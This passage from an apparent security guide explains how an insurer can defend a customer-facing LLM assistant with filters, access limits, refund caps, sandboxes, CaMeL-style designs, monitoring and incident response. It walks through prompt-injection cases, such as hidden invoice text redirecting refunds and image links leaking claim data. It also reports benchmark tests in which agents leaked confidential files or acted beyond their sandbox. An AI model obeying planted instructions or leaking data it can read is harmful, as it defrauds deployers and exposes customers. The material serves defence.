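Filters are most useful against attackers who don't adapt. Most injections researchers have found on public web pages are crude, and many pranksters give up after a refusal or two. Someone who plants instructions in an invoice and sends it to thousands of customers may never learn which copies a filter stopped. Against such attackers, a filter with a 90% detection rate prevents about 90% of the attempts.

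A fraudster who attacks the refund process directly can see each refusal and try again. If the filter misses 10% of attempts, the fraudster has a 90% chance of getting past it at least once in 22 independent tries, which a script can make in minutes. If the insurer suspends refunds on an account after three alarms, the chance falls to 27%. This makes further attacks considerably harder, because each new series of tries needs a new customer account. Honest customers need a way to appeal, since someone describing a suspicious fire may trigger the same false alarm three times in a row.

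The assistant should also give the same short refusal whatever triggered the alarm, and never display a score. This keeps useful feedback from automated searches, although the competition participants succeeded with only limited feedback.

False confidence in a filter does the most damage when it leads a company to loosen other controls. Suppose a filter stops 98% of known injections, so the insurer raises the refund limit from €200 to €2,000. Each attack that gets through can now cost ten times as much, and the most capable attackers are the likeliest to get through. The insurer should set limits on tools and data on the assumption that the filter can fail.

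### Setting a threshold on one's own traffic

A request that is harmless in one product may be a warning sign in another, as Eisele (2026) argues in *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, a guide to guardrails that follow a company's own policies. A question about how investigators recognise arson is routine in a tool for fire investigators but less so in an insurer's chat about a pending claim. In *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub*, Geada (2026) uses public test sets to test a guardrail configuration before deployment. Such tests can eliminate weak guardrails early, but they can't show the insurer how many of its own customers a guardrail would flag.

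The insurer can begin by deciding how many false alarms it can accept. If it can accept 50 a day, it needs a false positive rate of about 0.1%. It then runs the guardrail on 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, with blocking switched off, and sorts them by score. About ten will probably be hostile. Staff can read down from the highest score, set aside the real attacks, and put the threshold just below the score of the tenth harmless conversation. They don't have to read the rest, because lower scores don't affect the result.

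Ten false alarms in 10,000 could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%, or roughly 25 to 90 a day. A second sample from a later week will show whether the threshold still works, particularly after a storm, when many more customers write about damage.

The random sample contains too few attacks to measure how many the guardrail catches, so the insurer also needs to test it on attacks from its red teaming, including some that testers revised after seeing the guardrail's verdicts. If the guardrail catches only 40% of these attacks at the threshold that keeps false alarms to 50 a day, the insurer has to accept more false alarms or find a better guardrail.

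It's tempting to read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of an attack. This is roughly true only if the guardrail's scores are accurate and attacks are as common as in the data used to calibrate it. For different traffic, the odds need adjusting:

real odds = odds from the score × (odds of an attack in real traffic ÷ odds of an attack in the calibration data)

If half the calibration data were attacks, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an input from similar data is an attack. In the insurer's traffic, only 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, so the odds are 999 times lower, at 9 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.9%. The score would have to reach 0.999 before an attack was as likely as not. Lek and colleagues found that several leading guardrails often gave wrong verdicts with over 90% confidence, and a higher threshold won't remove false alarms that already have scores close to 1.

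One threshold also doesn't suit every purpose. Ahmed and colleagues use a lower one to flag a message for further checks and a higher one to block it. The insurer could send flagged conversations to a slower, more expensive judge. If that judge dismissed 90% of the 500 false alarms and kept 95% of the 45 true ones, about 93 alarms would remain, 46% of them real. The judge would read 545 conversations a day instead of 50,000. The flagging threshold can be lower for uploaded files, since a customer can usually wait an hour for someone to look at an invoice.

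A threshold can stop working even if the traffic stays the same. Delaunay found that Ollama, a program for running models locally, changed its formula for the "confidence" value between two versions. The same probabilities gave 0.63 under the old formula and 0.84 under the new one, so they would have triggered a rule that acts on values above 0.8 only after the update. Asking two questions in one request also changed up to 15% of some models' answers. The insurer should therefore keep its labelled sample and retest the guardrail on it whenever the guardrail, the software that runs it or the questions it asks are updated.

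## Limiting what the application can reach and do

Some attacks will get past the filters, so the insurer should design its assistant assuming that a stranger's text may control everything the model writes. It can then work out what damage the stranger could do with the assistant's tools and data, and limit that damage with ordinary software that works the same way whatever the model writes. *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) also covers what to build for when a model acts on text planted in a support ticket.

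### How often current models still obey

The assumption is reasonable even for the newest models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a company that sells AI security, plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks try to steal data, deploy ransomware or tamper with systems. Across the 21 models in the original test, 34.9% of the attacks succeeded, with rates ranging from 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. The rate was 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Carbon now has the lowest rate, 2.4%, but the margins of error are too wide to show that it is safer than Argon.

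PromptArmor has a commercial interest in high rates and based the attacks on its own threat research, so the low rates are more informative. If 50 attackers a day targeted the insurer's assistant and succeeded as often as these attacks did against the best model, about one would succeed each day.

The insurer would have to measure its own rate, which could be higher or lower. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that adapts the attacks and isolates one variable at a time.

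A planted instruction can look harmless. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth that only software could read. Both noticed that the document was odd and solved the sixth question anyway. This was a small test with a harmless task, and an extra algebra problem plausibly belongs in a quiz. But an instruction to update a supplier's bank details would seem just as plausible to an assistant processing an invoice.

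### Access rights

System instructions such as "only show customers their own claims" don't control access. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division and the security training organisation SANS regard such instructions as suggestions. Both recommend default-deny, where software refuses every action that nobody has explicitly allowed.

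At the insurer, the claims lookup should take the customer's identity from the login session and ignore anything the model writes about who is asking. If the model requests claim 4711, the database returns it only if it belongs to the logged-in customer. An attacker who hijacks the conversation through a fake invoice could still steal that customer's claims, but not those of other customers.

This control often fails because developers give the assistant a single account that can read every claim and rely on later code to remove what the customer shouldn't see. One mistake in that code exposes the whole database. Search indexes cause a similar problem, since they hold copies of documents and may keep old permissions after an employee changes jobs.

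Limiting an assistant to its user's access rights also gives little protection when those rights are very broad. A claims handler at an insurer may be allowed to open 100,000 claims, so an assistant with the same rights could leak all of them. The insurer can instead restrict the assistant to the claim the handler has open.

*Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) summarises guidance that security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued in May. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and as few privileges as possible, and starting with low-risk tasks. If the assistant has its own identity, the insurer can allow only actions that both the assistant and the user may take, and can see from the logs which of them acted.

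### Narrow tools

A tool that can run any database query or pay any account gives an attacker many possible actions. The insurer's refund tool could accept only a claim number and an amount, and always pay the bank account on file. Hidden text in an invoice then couldn't redirect the money, because the tool would have no field for a payee.

Narrow tools can still be dangerous in combination. If the assistant can also change the bank account on file, an attacker can have it change the account and then request the refund. Testers should therefore look for harmful sequences of calls as well as harmful single calls. Developers also tend to widen tools over time, for example by adding an optional "send to another account" field for a rare case. The insurer should review the list of tools and fields at every release and remove those that nobody uses.

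*The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving an application more tools and permissions than it needs, rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list.

### What a refund cap is worth

Suppose attackers try 50 times a day to get a refund that the rules forbid, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. On average, one attempt succeeds every two days. The insurer loses about €100 a day if each refund is capped at €200, and about €2,500 a day if the cap is €5,000.

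The table assumes that each attacker tries only once. An attacker with 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of at least one success, so about 32 of 50 such attackers would get a refund.

| Tries per day | Expected daily loss, €200 cap | Expected daily loss, €5,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 attackers, 1 try each | €100 | €2,500 |
| 50 attackers, 3 tries each | About €300 | About €7,400 |
| 50 attackers, 100 tries each | About €6,300 | About €158,000 |

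The insurer therefore needs to limit retries as well as apply the €200 cap. It should also limit refunds per customer, because even with the lower cap, attackers who kept going after their first success would collect about €10,000 a day in the last case.

Attackers can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts, so the payment system should also count refunds per policy and per bank account. It must check the limit and record the payment in one step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive at the same moment may both pass the check before either is recorded.

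A cap on total refunds also limits the insurer's losses from attacks it didn't foresee. For example, the assistant could pay out at most €3,000 a day and pass further refunds to staff. An attacker could deliberately use up that budget and make honest customers wait, but a delay costs less to put right than a large theft.

Caps can limit other losses in the same way. The insurer could let the handlers' assistant open no more than 20 claims an hour, and set a daily spending limit on the model so that nobody can run up a large bill with long requests. Caps on data protect less than caps on money, though, because a single leaked medical report may do serious harm.

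### Isolating code

Some applications let the model write and run code, for instance to add up the items in a customer's spreadsheet. An attacker who controls the model can then run code inside the company's systems. The usual protection is to run the code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from everything else. It should contain only the file being processed, with no passwords or network connection, and the software should delete the sandbox after each task.

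Sandboxes often fail because of exceptions made for convenience, such as a shared folder or internet access for downloading software components. A sandbox can also work as intended and still allow too much. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs without escaping the sandbox.

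### Closing the ways out

To keep stolen data from leaving the application, the insurer's reply window should load images only from the insurer's own server and remove links to outside sites. The server that runs the assistant should be able to contact only a short list of addresses, such as the model provider's. These rules would have stopped the fake invoice attack even when the model followed the invoice's instructions.

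The list of permitted addresses is the weak point. In SearchLeak, the data left through a Microsoft service that the browser policy allowed, so testers should check whether any permitted service forwards requests or lets outsiders read its logs. Data can also leave through ordinary features such as email and shared documents.

Agents may publish confidential material even when no attacker is involved. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes a test by Cyberhaven, which sells data security software. Agents based on five models had to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. They could read internal files, including board papers and customer data marked as confidential. The agents made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs, although they often recognised that it was confidential. The three models with downloadable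 weights leaked in 57 of their 60 runs, so the other two leaked in 30 of 40.

Only 16 of those 57 leaks exposed entire confidential files. Agents also leaked facts by copying them from confidential files into new text, and a control that only stops marked files from leaving would miss those facts. It is better to separate permission to read from permission to publish. An agent that writes an internal analysis may need the board papers, but it doesn't need a tool that makes documents public.

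Cyberhaven tested one simulated company and one task, so the 87% doesn't predict how often other agents leak. The evidence that leaks occurred is stronger, because people reviewed 29 of the runs and confirmed that information had become public in all of them. Cyberhaven didn't test its own product, so the results aren't evidence that the product would help.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from researchers at Microsoft and a Chinese university, also measures leaks by agents in simulated companies. Leak rates on its 125 tasks ranged from 16% to 51%, according to daily.dev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data*, and more capable models leaked more. An insurer therefore shouldn't expect its next model upgrade to solve the problem. It is safer to leave out of the prompt any data that the task doesn't need.

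### Human approval

The insurer can require a person's approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying a large refund or deleting a claim. The tool itself should hold the action until approval arrives, because this safeguard is of little use if it depends on the model requesting approval. In 69 of the 87 Cyberhaven runs that leaked, the agent never raised the confidential material with the user, and in 54 the information was public before the user had replied.

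The test didn't measure how well an attentive reviewer would have done, because the simulated user always told the agent to use its own judgement. Real reviewers fail differently, by approving requests out of habit. If a claims handler sees 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is fraudulent, the handler approves nearly 1,000 honest requests between frauds, and may hardly read them after a few weeks.

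The insurer can reduce the number of approval requests by requiring approval only for refunds above the cap. It can also measure whether approval works by occasionally adding fake requests that a careful handler would reject. If handlers approve 6 of 20 fakes, the control stops roughly 70% of such requests, which is too few to justify raising any limits.

The approval screen should take the claim, the amount and the bank account directly from the tool call rather than from the model's summary, since a hijacked model could write a misleading one. Each approval should cover one exact request and become invalid if anything in that request changes.

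Who approves an action also matters. A customer who confirms each payment can catch one that came from a fake invoice, but asking a fraudster to confirm their own refund achieves nothing. Sometimes a delay works better than approval. If the insurer holds unusual refunds for 24 hours, it can still cancel them, although honest customers have to wait.

### CaMeL

The controls described so far limit what a hijacked model can do. Some designs go further and prevent untrusted text from choosing the actions at all. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. If a customer asked the insurer's assistant to compare an invoice with a claim, it would work as follows:

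1. A model with no access to the invoice reads the customer's request and writes a short program: open the invoice, extract the total, look up the claim, compare the two, reply.
2. A separate model reads the invoice and returns the total. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before every tool call, the software checks these labels against the insurer's rules. One rule might be that a payee's account number must never come from an uploaded file.

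Hidden text in the invoice could still cause a wrong total, but it couldn't add a step to the program. On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security (67% in an earlier version of the paper), compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it more expensive to run.

If the insurer lost the same seven percentage points, 3,500 more conversations a day would go to staff. It could avoid most of this extra work by using such a design only for conversations that involve an uploaded file or a payment.

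CaMeL's guarantee doesn't prevent an invoice from causing a false summary, because a false summary requires no forbidden action. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if the rules require users to confirm too many actions, users will approve them out of habit. The design also works poorly for tasks such as "do what this email asks", where the user wants the email's contents to determine what happens.

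Later work tried the idea on agents that operate a computer through its screen, where planning in advance is much harder. Foerster and colleagues (2026) report in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that their version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. They also report that a manipulated screen can still steer the agent down a harmful path that its plan already contains. For now, a general office agent loses a lot of performance with this approach. The insurer's assistant is an easier case because it has only a few fixed tools.

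### Simpler design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. The examples below apply the designs to the insurer.

| Pattern | Example | What the insurer gives up |
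|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks "show claim status" from a fixed list and never reads the result | Any request that isn't on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it opens the invoice | Changing course when the invoice reveals something new |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each invoice and returns only a number | Details that don't fit the permitted format |
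| Dual model | A model without tools reads the invoice, and the model with tools sees only a placeholder | Decisions that depend on what the invoice says |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Some flexibility, and more money per request |
| Context minimisation | Software turns the customer's message into a search, then removes the message before the model writes the reply | Answers that reflect the customer's exact words |

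The paper discusses ten case studies, including a customer service chatbot, but doesn't measure how many tasks an application could no longer do under each pattern. The insurer would have to test each design on its own common requests. The patterns also protect different things. For instance, a fixed plan stops an invoice from adding a refund, but if the plan already includes one, the invoice may still influence the amount.

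### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply because it only requires a company to list what an agent can do. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If an agent needs all three, Meta wants it to be supervised by a person or checked in some other reliable way. The insurer's assistant has all three, since it reads invoices, looks up claims and pays refunds. The insurer could split the work between two sessions. The first would read the invoice and look up the claim, but couldn't pay. A new session would make the payment, and would receive only a claim number and an amount that ordinary software had checked. If it also received a free-text note from the first session,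 the note could contain hidden instructions from the invoice.

Meta published no figures on how many tasks the rule prevents agents from doing. Willison objected that an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm, because untrusted input and the power to change things are dangerous together even without private data. Meta then changed the label for such combinations from "safe" to "lower risk". The objection applies to the insurer, because a fraudster wants the refund and may not care about anybody's claim history. The rule is useful for spotting the riskiest designs, but an assistant that satisfies it still needs caps.

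### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

A company with several agents has to enforce its limits in software from several makers. The Agent Control Standard, which OWASP (2026) presented in September, is an attempt to give that software a common interface. Version 0.1.0 had appeared in May, according to Fogel's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (2026). Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, helped found the project and sells runtime controls. Two of the project's coordinators work for Zenity, another security vendor, according to TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance*.

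The Agent Control Standard relies on hooks, which are points where the agent's software pauses and sends details of what it is about to do to a separate program called a Guardian Agent. A May 2026 draft requires hooks at at least six points: the start and end of a session, the user's message or other trigger, each tool call, its result, and the reply. The guardian can allow, deny or modify the action, ask a person, or defer the decision. The software must also reject copies of old requests and keep a log in which each entry depends on the one before, so that later tampering can be detected.

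Some other parts are optional, including labels that record where each piece of data came from and an inventory of the agent's components. Designs like CaMeL depend on such labels, so a product that meets only the basic requirements can't support those designs. The standard also leaves the deployer to write the rules, so a vendor can comply fully even if the insurer's guardian permits refunds of any size.

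*Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (bar-capsule, June 2026) proposed example code to connect three agent products to a guardian. A reviewer found that two of the three connectors let an action proceed if they didn't recognise the guardian's answer. The connectors also used the wrong message format, but the tests passed because the test guardian used the same wrong format. The reviewer added that blocking an action after a tool has run can't undo it.

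bar-capsule corrected the format and the handling of unknown answers. But if the guardian gives no answer at all, the corrected code follows the standard's default, which is to let the action proceed and record that it did. For refunds, the insurer should switch this setting to block.

Version 0.1 of the Agent Control Standard is a public preview, according to a project page. The project plans to wait until version 3 to extend two widely used protocols, which connect agents to tools and to each other, so that they support denying and modifying actions. Buyers should check which standard a vendor means, because Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* is a separate project with the same initials.

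Montenegro (2026), in *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, raises a problem the standard isn't meant to solve. People authorise agents to pursue a goal, but the guardian has to judge single actions. A customer who writes "please sort out my burst pipe claim" may or may not have agreed to a change of bank details, and no runtime control can determine what the customer permitted if nobody recorded it. The insurer would have to decide in advance which tool calls each kind of request allows and have the assistant ask the customer about the rest.

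## Monitoring and incident response

A customer might phone the insurer in June because a stranger knew the details of their burst pipe claim. The assistant may have leaked them in March, when the customer uploaded a fake invoice, or the leak may have had nothing to do with the assistant. To find out, the insurer needs records of what the assistant read, wrote and did in the March conversation. Repeating the conversation won't settle the question, because the model's replies vary and the insurer may have changed the assistant's instructions since then.

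### What to record

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, lists what investigators need. The table adapts that list to the March conversation.

| Record | What the insurer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| User identity, session number and time | Who was logged in, and what else that account did |
| Versions of the model, system instructions, tools and guardrails | Whether testers had approved this combination |
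| Customer's message and the model's raw reply | Whether the reply contained an image address with claim data |
| Uploaded files and retrieved passages, with source and version | Where the hidden instructions came from, and who else uploaded the same file |
| Tool calls, with their details and results | Which claims the assistant opened |
| Guardrail decisions, scores and time-outs | Whether the filter passed the invoice or never inspected it |
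| Human approvals | Who approved an action, and what the screen showed them |

Every record needs the session number, or nobody can put the events in order. The raw reply is especially important because it may be the only trace of a successful leak on the insurer's own servers, since the customer's browser loads the images.

### Privacy and retention

A complete log contains whatever customers told the insurer about their health, homes and bank accounts, so it is worth stealing. In November 2026 an intruder broke into the servers of NEAR AI, which runs models for other companies. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder took the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents, and logs also exposed two customers' access keys.

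Records can also leak without a break-in. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro searched public code repositories for secrets such as passwords and keys. It found 1,122 in a coding agent's local settings files and another 1,160 in places such as old file versions and saved agent conversations.

The insurer can store less and still keep the evidence. Its software can remove passwords and card numbers before writing the log, and replace customers' names with codes. It can record a retrieved passage by document number and version, provided the document store keeps old versions. If the software blanked out every claim number, investigators couldn't tell whose claim had leaked. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring the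 share of sensitive fields that the software masks, and investigating at once if that share falls.

EU data protection law lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. If the insurer deleted everything after 30 days, by June nobody could explain the March leak. It might instead keep full conversations for six months, and records of versions, tool calls and guardrail decisions for two years. Answers about cover could go into the claim file, since disputes can take a long time. The ruling in Moffatt, for example, came more than a year after the chat. These periods are examples, and the insurer's lawyers would have to set the real ones. If the insurer suspects an incident, it should stop deleting any records that may concern it.

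### The case for monitoring the whole application

In a February 2026 position paper, Zhang and colleagues start from the principle that no complex software is free of defects, and add that language models have failures nobody can fully rule out. A deployer should therefore expect successful attacks as a normal part of operation and prepare to detect them.

The paper argues that neither red teaming nor guardrails can do the job of monitoring. Red teaming is "episodic" and covers only the attacks that testers thought of in advance. Guardrails are "localized" because each one judges particular inputs, outputs or actions without seeing how events at different stages are connected. The paper lists 14 kinds of threat and the signals to record for each, such as a document that repeatedly appears shortly before a violation, or a user who keeps rewording a refused request.

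Forty customers of an insurer might upload the same fake invoice in one week, with each copy scoring just below the filter's threshold. In 12 of those conversations, the reply window might then block an outside image. No single check would reveal the campaign, but an analyst who can search the linked records could find it in minutes.

The paper is persuasive about the gaps in red teaming and guardrails. Its claim that the lack of monitoring is the "primary barrier" to trustworthy use is less persuasive, because the paper tests no monitoring system and reports no detection rates. Monitoring also relies on many of the same imperfect detectors as guardrails. An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, while the €200 refund cap works even when nobody is on duty.

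### What alerts cost

The detector in the earlier example raised about 545 alarms a day. If each takes five minutes to review, they require 45 hours of work a day, or about six full-time staff. The second judge in that example reduced the number to 93 a day, which one person could review.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises workshops that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants reported a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, and it was often unclear what a company planned to do after detecting an anomaly.

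Zhang and colleagues recommend starting with fixed rules that need little computing power and using a language model for the ambiguous cases. The best rules flag events that honest customers rarely cause, such as a refund request above the cap or a reply containing an outside image address. The insurer can also plant decoys, such as a few invented claims in its database, and raise an alarm whenever the assistant opens one. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes an intruder who stole stored prompts from a company that runs AI models and then tried the credentials in them. Five were decoys that the security company Dragos had planted.

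Alerts can be hard to label. An insurance customer who asks three times how investigators find the cause of a fire may be planning fraud or may just be worried, and the transcript may not show which. Reviewers should be able to choose "unclear" and return to the case once the insurer has decided the claim. If they have to guess, their guesses will end up in the data the insurer uses to set its alert thresholds.

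Attacks that raise no alarm don't get labels. In the example, the detector misses 5 of 50 attacks a day, which are mixed in with more than 49,000 harmless conversations. A reviewer who read 500 randomly chosen conversations a day would find a missed attack about once every 20 days. It is quicker to send known attacks from test accounts and count how many reach a reviewer.

### Responding to an incident

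CoSAI makes one person, the incident commander, accountable for declaring an incident and for taking the model offline. Microsoft adds that the commander doesn't have to be the deepest technical expert, as long as everyone knows who is in charge. For the fake invoice, the insurer could assign the decisions like this:

| Step | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Confirm that claim data left the application, and estimate how many customers it concerns | The duty analyst rates the alert; the incident commander declares an incident |
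| Contain | Switch off file uploads and outside images | The duty engineer can switch off a tool or feature; the commander decides on anything larger |
| Preserve evidence | Stop log deletion; copy the invoice, the settings and the full prompts | The lead investigator |
| Notify | Inform customers, authorities, the model provider and vendors as needed | The head of legal, with text from communications staff |
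| Fix | Repair the reply window, then repeat the attack and variations of it | The owner of the website repairs it; the commander approves the restart |
| Add to the tests | Turn the invoice into a permanent test | The security lead, who alone can remove it |

The insurer needs at least three levels of containment:

- It switches off one tool. If 5% of conversations involve a refund, an hour without the refund tool delays about 100 customers.
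- It falls back to a simpler mode, in which the assistant answers only from public policy documents and can't read files or claims.
- It stops the service and shows a page with a phone number.

Like the refund cap, these switches must be in ordinary software. The duty engineer should be able to use the first switch without asking anybody, because using it on a false alarm does little harm. CoSAI recommends discussing a practice scenario every quarter and testing containment in technical drills. The insurer may discover in such a drill that nobody on the night shift has the necessary password.

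Microsoft advises stopping ongoing harm before investigating, while CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment. The insurer can mostly reconcile the two by making copies first only when a containment step would destroy evidence. It can switch off uploads immediately because that erases nothing. Before clearing the assistant's memory or deleting a poisoned document, it should take the few minutes needed to make a copy.

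Legal deadlines for notification can be short, and several may apply to the same incident. CoSAI lists the GDPR for breaches of personal data and DORA for financial institutions. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The insurer's lawyers should determine before launch which of these laws apply to the assistant.

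After the restart, the insurer should watch the repaired feature more closely than usual. CoSAI recommends a review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident, to find faults in the system rather than to blame people.

### Cursor's stolen agent traces

Coding agents handle many passwords and can expose them even without an attacker. In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) describes an assistant that couldn't find its configuration file, collected all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords.

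A larger incident in autumn 2026 involved traces, which are records of the work done by agents in Cursor's coding assistant. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, explains that the company had shared traces with Fireworks, a vendor that trains and runs models. Users had permitted this use, and most of the traces dated from 2025. Fireworks exposed the access key, and an attacker used it to copy the traces.

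A few traces contained unredacted credentials. The attacker used these to get into some of the business software that Cursor used and found more data, including credentials that users had sent to the support team. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen credential to place malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one.

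Cursor's monitoring detected the intrusion. The company deactivated the vendor's key, began replacing credentials and temporarily switched off more services than the evidence required. It published a warning on 30 October and sent affected teams lists of the keys they had to replace. It last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November and blocked that attempt.

The most important missing control was removing credentials from the traces before Cursor stored and shared them. Credentials that worked only from approved locations would also have been less useful to the thief. Cursor has since restricted network access in this way where it can, and it now scans more internal data for secrets. Deleting the 2025 traces sooner would have left less to steal. The traces concerned fewer than 0.05% of users, which shows how little data an attacker needs.

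Cursor used other records to limit the damage. They showed whose traces the attacker had copied and which users had requested the malicious versions, so Cursor could warn them individually. Its update doesn't give the times of the first theft or the first alert, so outsiders can't judge how quickly the monitoring worked. The update describes the detection before it describes the malicious extension, which suggests that the attacker still had a working credential after the response began.

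Together AI had a similar failure. According to Faisal, one of its own coding agents published a credential that gave access to samples of customers' prompts from June and July, which the company had kept for testing. Together AI now checks all proposed code changes for credentials and, by default, stores no data for new accounts.

### Regression tests

After every change, a regression test repeats the input that caused a past failure to check whether the failure has returned. To turn a real incident into a test, the insurer replaces the customer's details with invented ones. Otherwise, the process is like retesting a red-teaming finding.

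Each control needs its own test. Suppose a new model ignores the hidden text in the invoice, but a developer has accidentally allowed outside images again. A test of the whole application would pass, and the fault would go unnoticed until somebody wrote an invoice with hidden text that the model followed. A second test should therefore send a reply with an outside image address directly to the reply window. One attempt per test run is enough because the rule is fixed.

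### Which changes call for new tests

Some changes require new red-team attacks as well as regression tests. The security lead should decide how much testing each change needs, because the developer who made it usually wants to release it.

| Change | What could go wrong | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | It refuses different requests or follows hidden text more readily | All critical scenarios with newly written attacks, honest questions, and the error rates of guardrails and judges |
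| System instructions | A line meant to make replies friendlier weakens the refund rule | Refund fraud and questions about cover |
| Data source | Outsiders can write to it, or it ignores access rights | Hidden instructions in that source, and requests from users without permission |
| Tool | It is harmless alone but dangerous together with an older one | Forged calls, and sequences that combine it with each existing tool |
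| User group | Brokers can open many clients' claims, or new customers write in Polish | Access between clients, typical questions from the group, and its false positive rate |

### Noticing a silent model update

A model provider may change a model without changing its name. Zhang and colleagues warn that such updates can alter output formats or how tools behave, and they recommend keeping a fingerprint of each outside model. The insurer should first ask for a fixed, dated version and a contractual promise of notice of changes. It should also log any version number returned with a reply.

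To fingerprint the model's behavior, the insurer can send it the same 200 requests every night with the same settings. Software then compares the number of refusals, reply lengths, tool choices and number of format errors with the previous month's. If the model normally refuses about 20 of the 200 requests, an alarm set for fewer than 8 or more than 32 refusals would produce a false alarm roughly once a year. Smaller changes will take several nights to detect.

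Live traffic provides far more data but is harder to interpret, because a storm can change the questions customers ask overnight. If the results for a fixed set of requests change, the cause has to be either the provider or the insurer's own software, and the version log should show whether the insurer changed anything that day. If the insurer changed nothing, it should treat the shift as a new model version, run the regression tests at once and switch off refunds if a critical test fails. The provider may not restore the old version, so the insurer also needs a second model that it has already tested.

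## Deciding whether to launch

After eleven weeks of testing, the insurer has attack results and repair records, and the product owner wants a launch date. The insurer's safety system consists of the controls, tests, responsible people and procedures that keep the assistant's failures rare and limited. If one part is missing, a good result for another can't make up for it. For instance, a strong filter doesn't help a customer who has received a wrong answer and can't find anyone to correct it.

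### The pre-launch table

The insurer can launch when every row has evidence and nothing in the last column is true. The numbers are examples.

| Component | Evidence that it works | Person responsible | Launch is blocked if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written use policy | Two people applied it separately to 50 sample requests and agreed on at least 45 | Head of legal | It doesn't cover a feature that customers will have |
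| Test plan | Its date is earlier than the first attack, and every critical and high scenario has a result | Security lead | A critical scenario remains untested |
| Internal findings | Retest records for the version that will launch | Security lead, with a named owner for each repair | A critical finding is open |
| Outside findings | The testers' own report, including what they could not test | Head of internal audit | A critical finding is open, or the testers had no access to refunds or claims |
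| Guardrails | Detection rate on revised attacks, and false positive rate on real conversations | Head of engineering | They raise over 50 false alarms a day, or a refund goes through while they are disconnected |
| Permission limits | Forged requests sent straight to each tool | Owners of the claims and payment systems | One forged request succeeds |
| Monitoring | Known attacks sent from test accounts, by day and at night | Head of security operations | Fewer than nine in ten reach a reviewer within an hour |
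| Incident plan | A drill in which the duty engineer switched off refunds | Incident commander | The drill took over 15 minutes |
| User reporting and appeal | Test complaints sent through the customer's own screen | Head of customer service | A complaint gets no human answer within two working days |

Each row needs a named person rather than a department, so that the insurer can ask someone at short notice why a cell is empty. The evidence must also apply to the version that customers will use. If the model provider replaces the model a week before launch, the insurer must repeat the tests behind the findings and guardrails rows.

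The US standards agency NIST suggests that a use policy include criteria for which queries an application should refuse. It also suggests giving users thorough instructions for sending feedback, along with any means of recourse. At the insurer, a "report this answer" button could save the session number so the customer doesn't have to describe the conversation. Whoever handles the complaint needs authority to pay. Air Canada admitted its chatbot's error to Moffatt, who still had to go to a tribunal to get the money.

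### Setting release criteria before the results

A release criterion is a condition, fixed before testing, that the application must meet to launch. NIST recommends minimum thresholds as part of a "go/no-go" procedure but leaves the numbers to each organisation.

For some failures the criterion should be a rule that ordinary software enforces. The claims lookup must reject every forged request for another customer's claim, and a single success blocks the launch. No such rule can prevent every false promise of cover, so for those the insurer has to work back from the loss it can bear:

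highest acceptable rate = acceptable daily loss ÷ (conversations per day × average cost of a failure)

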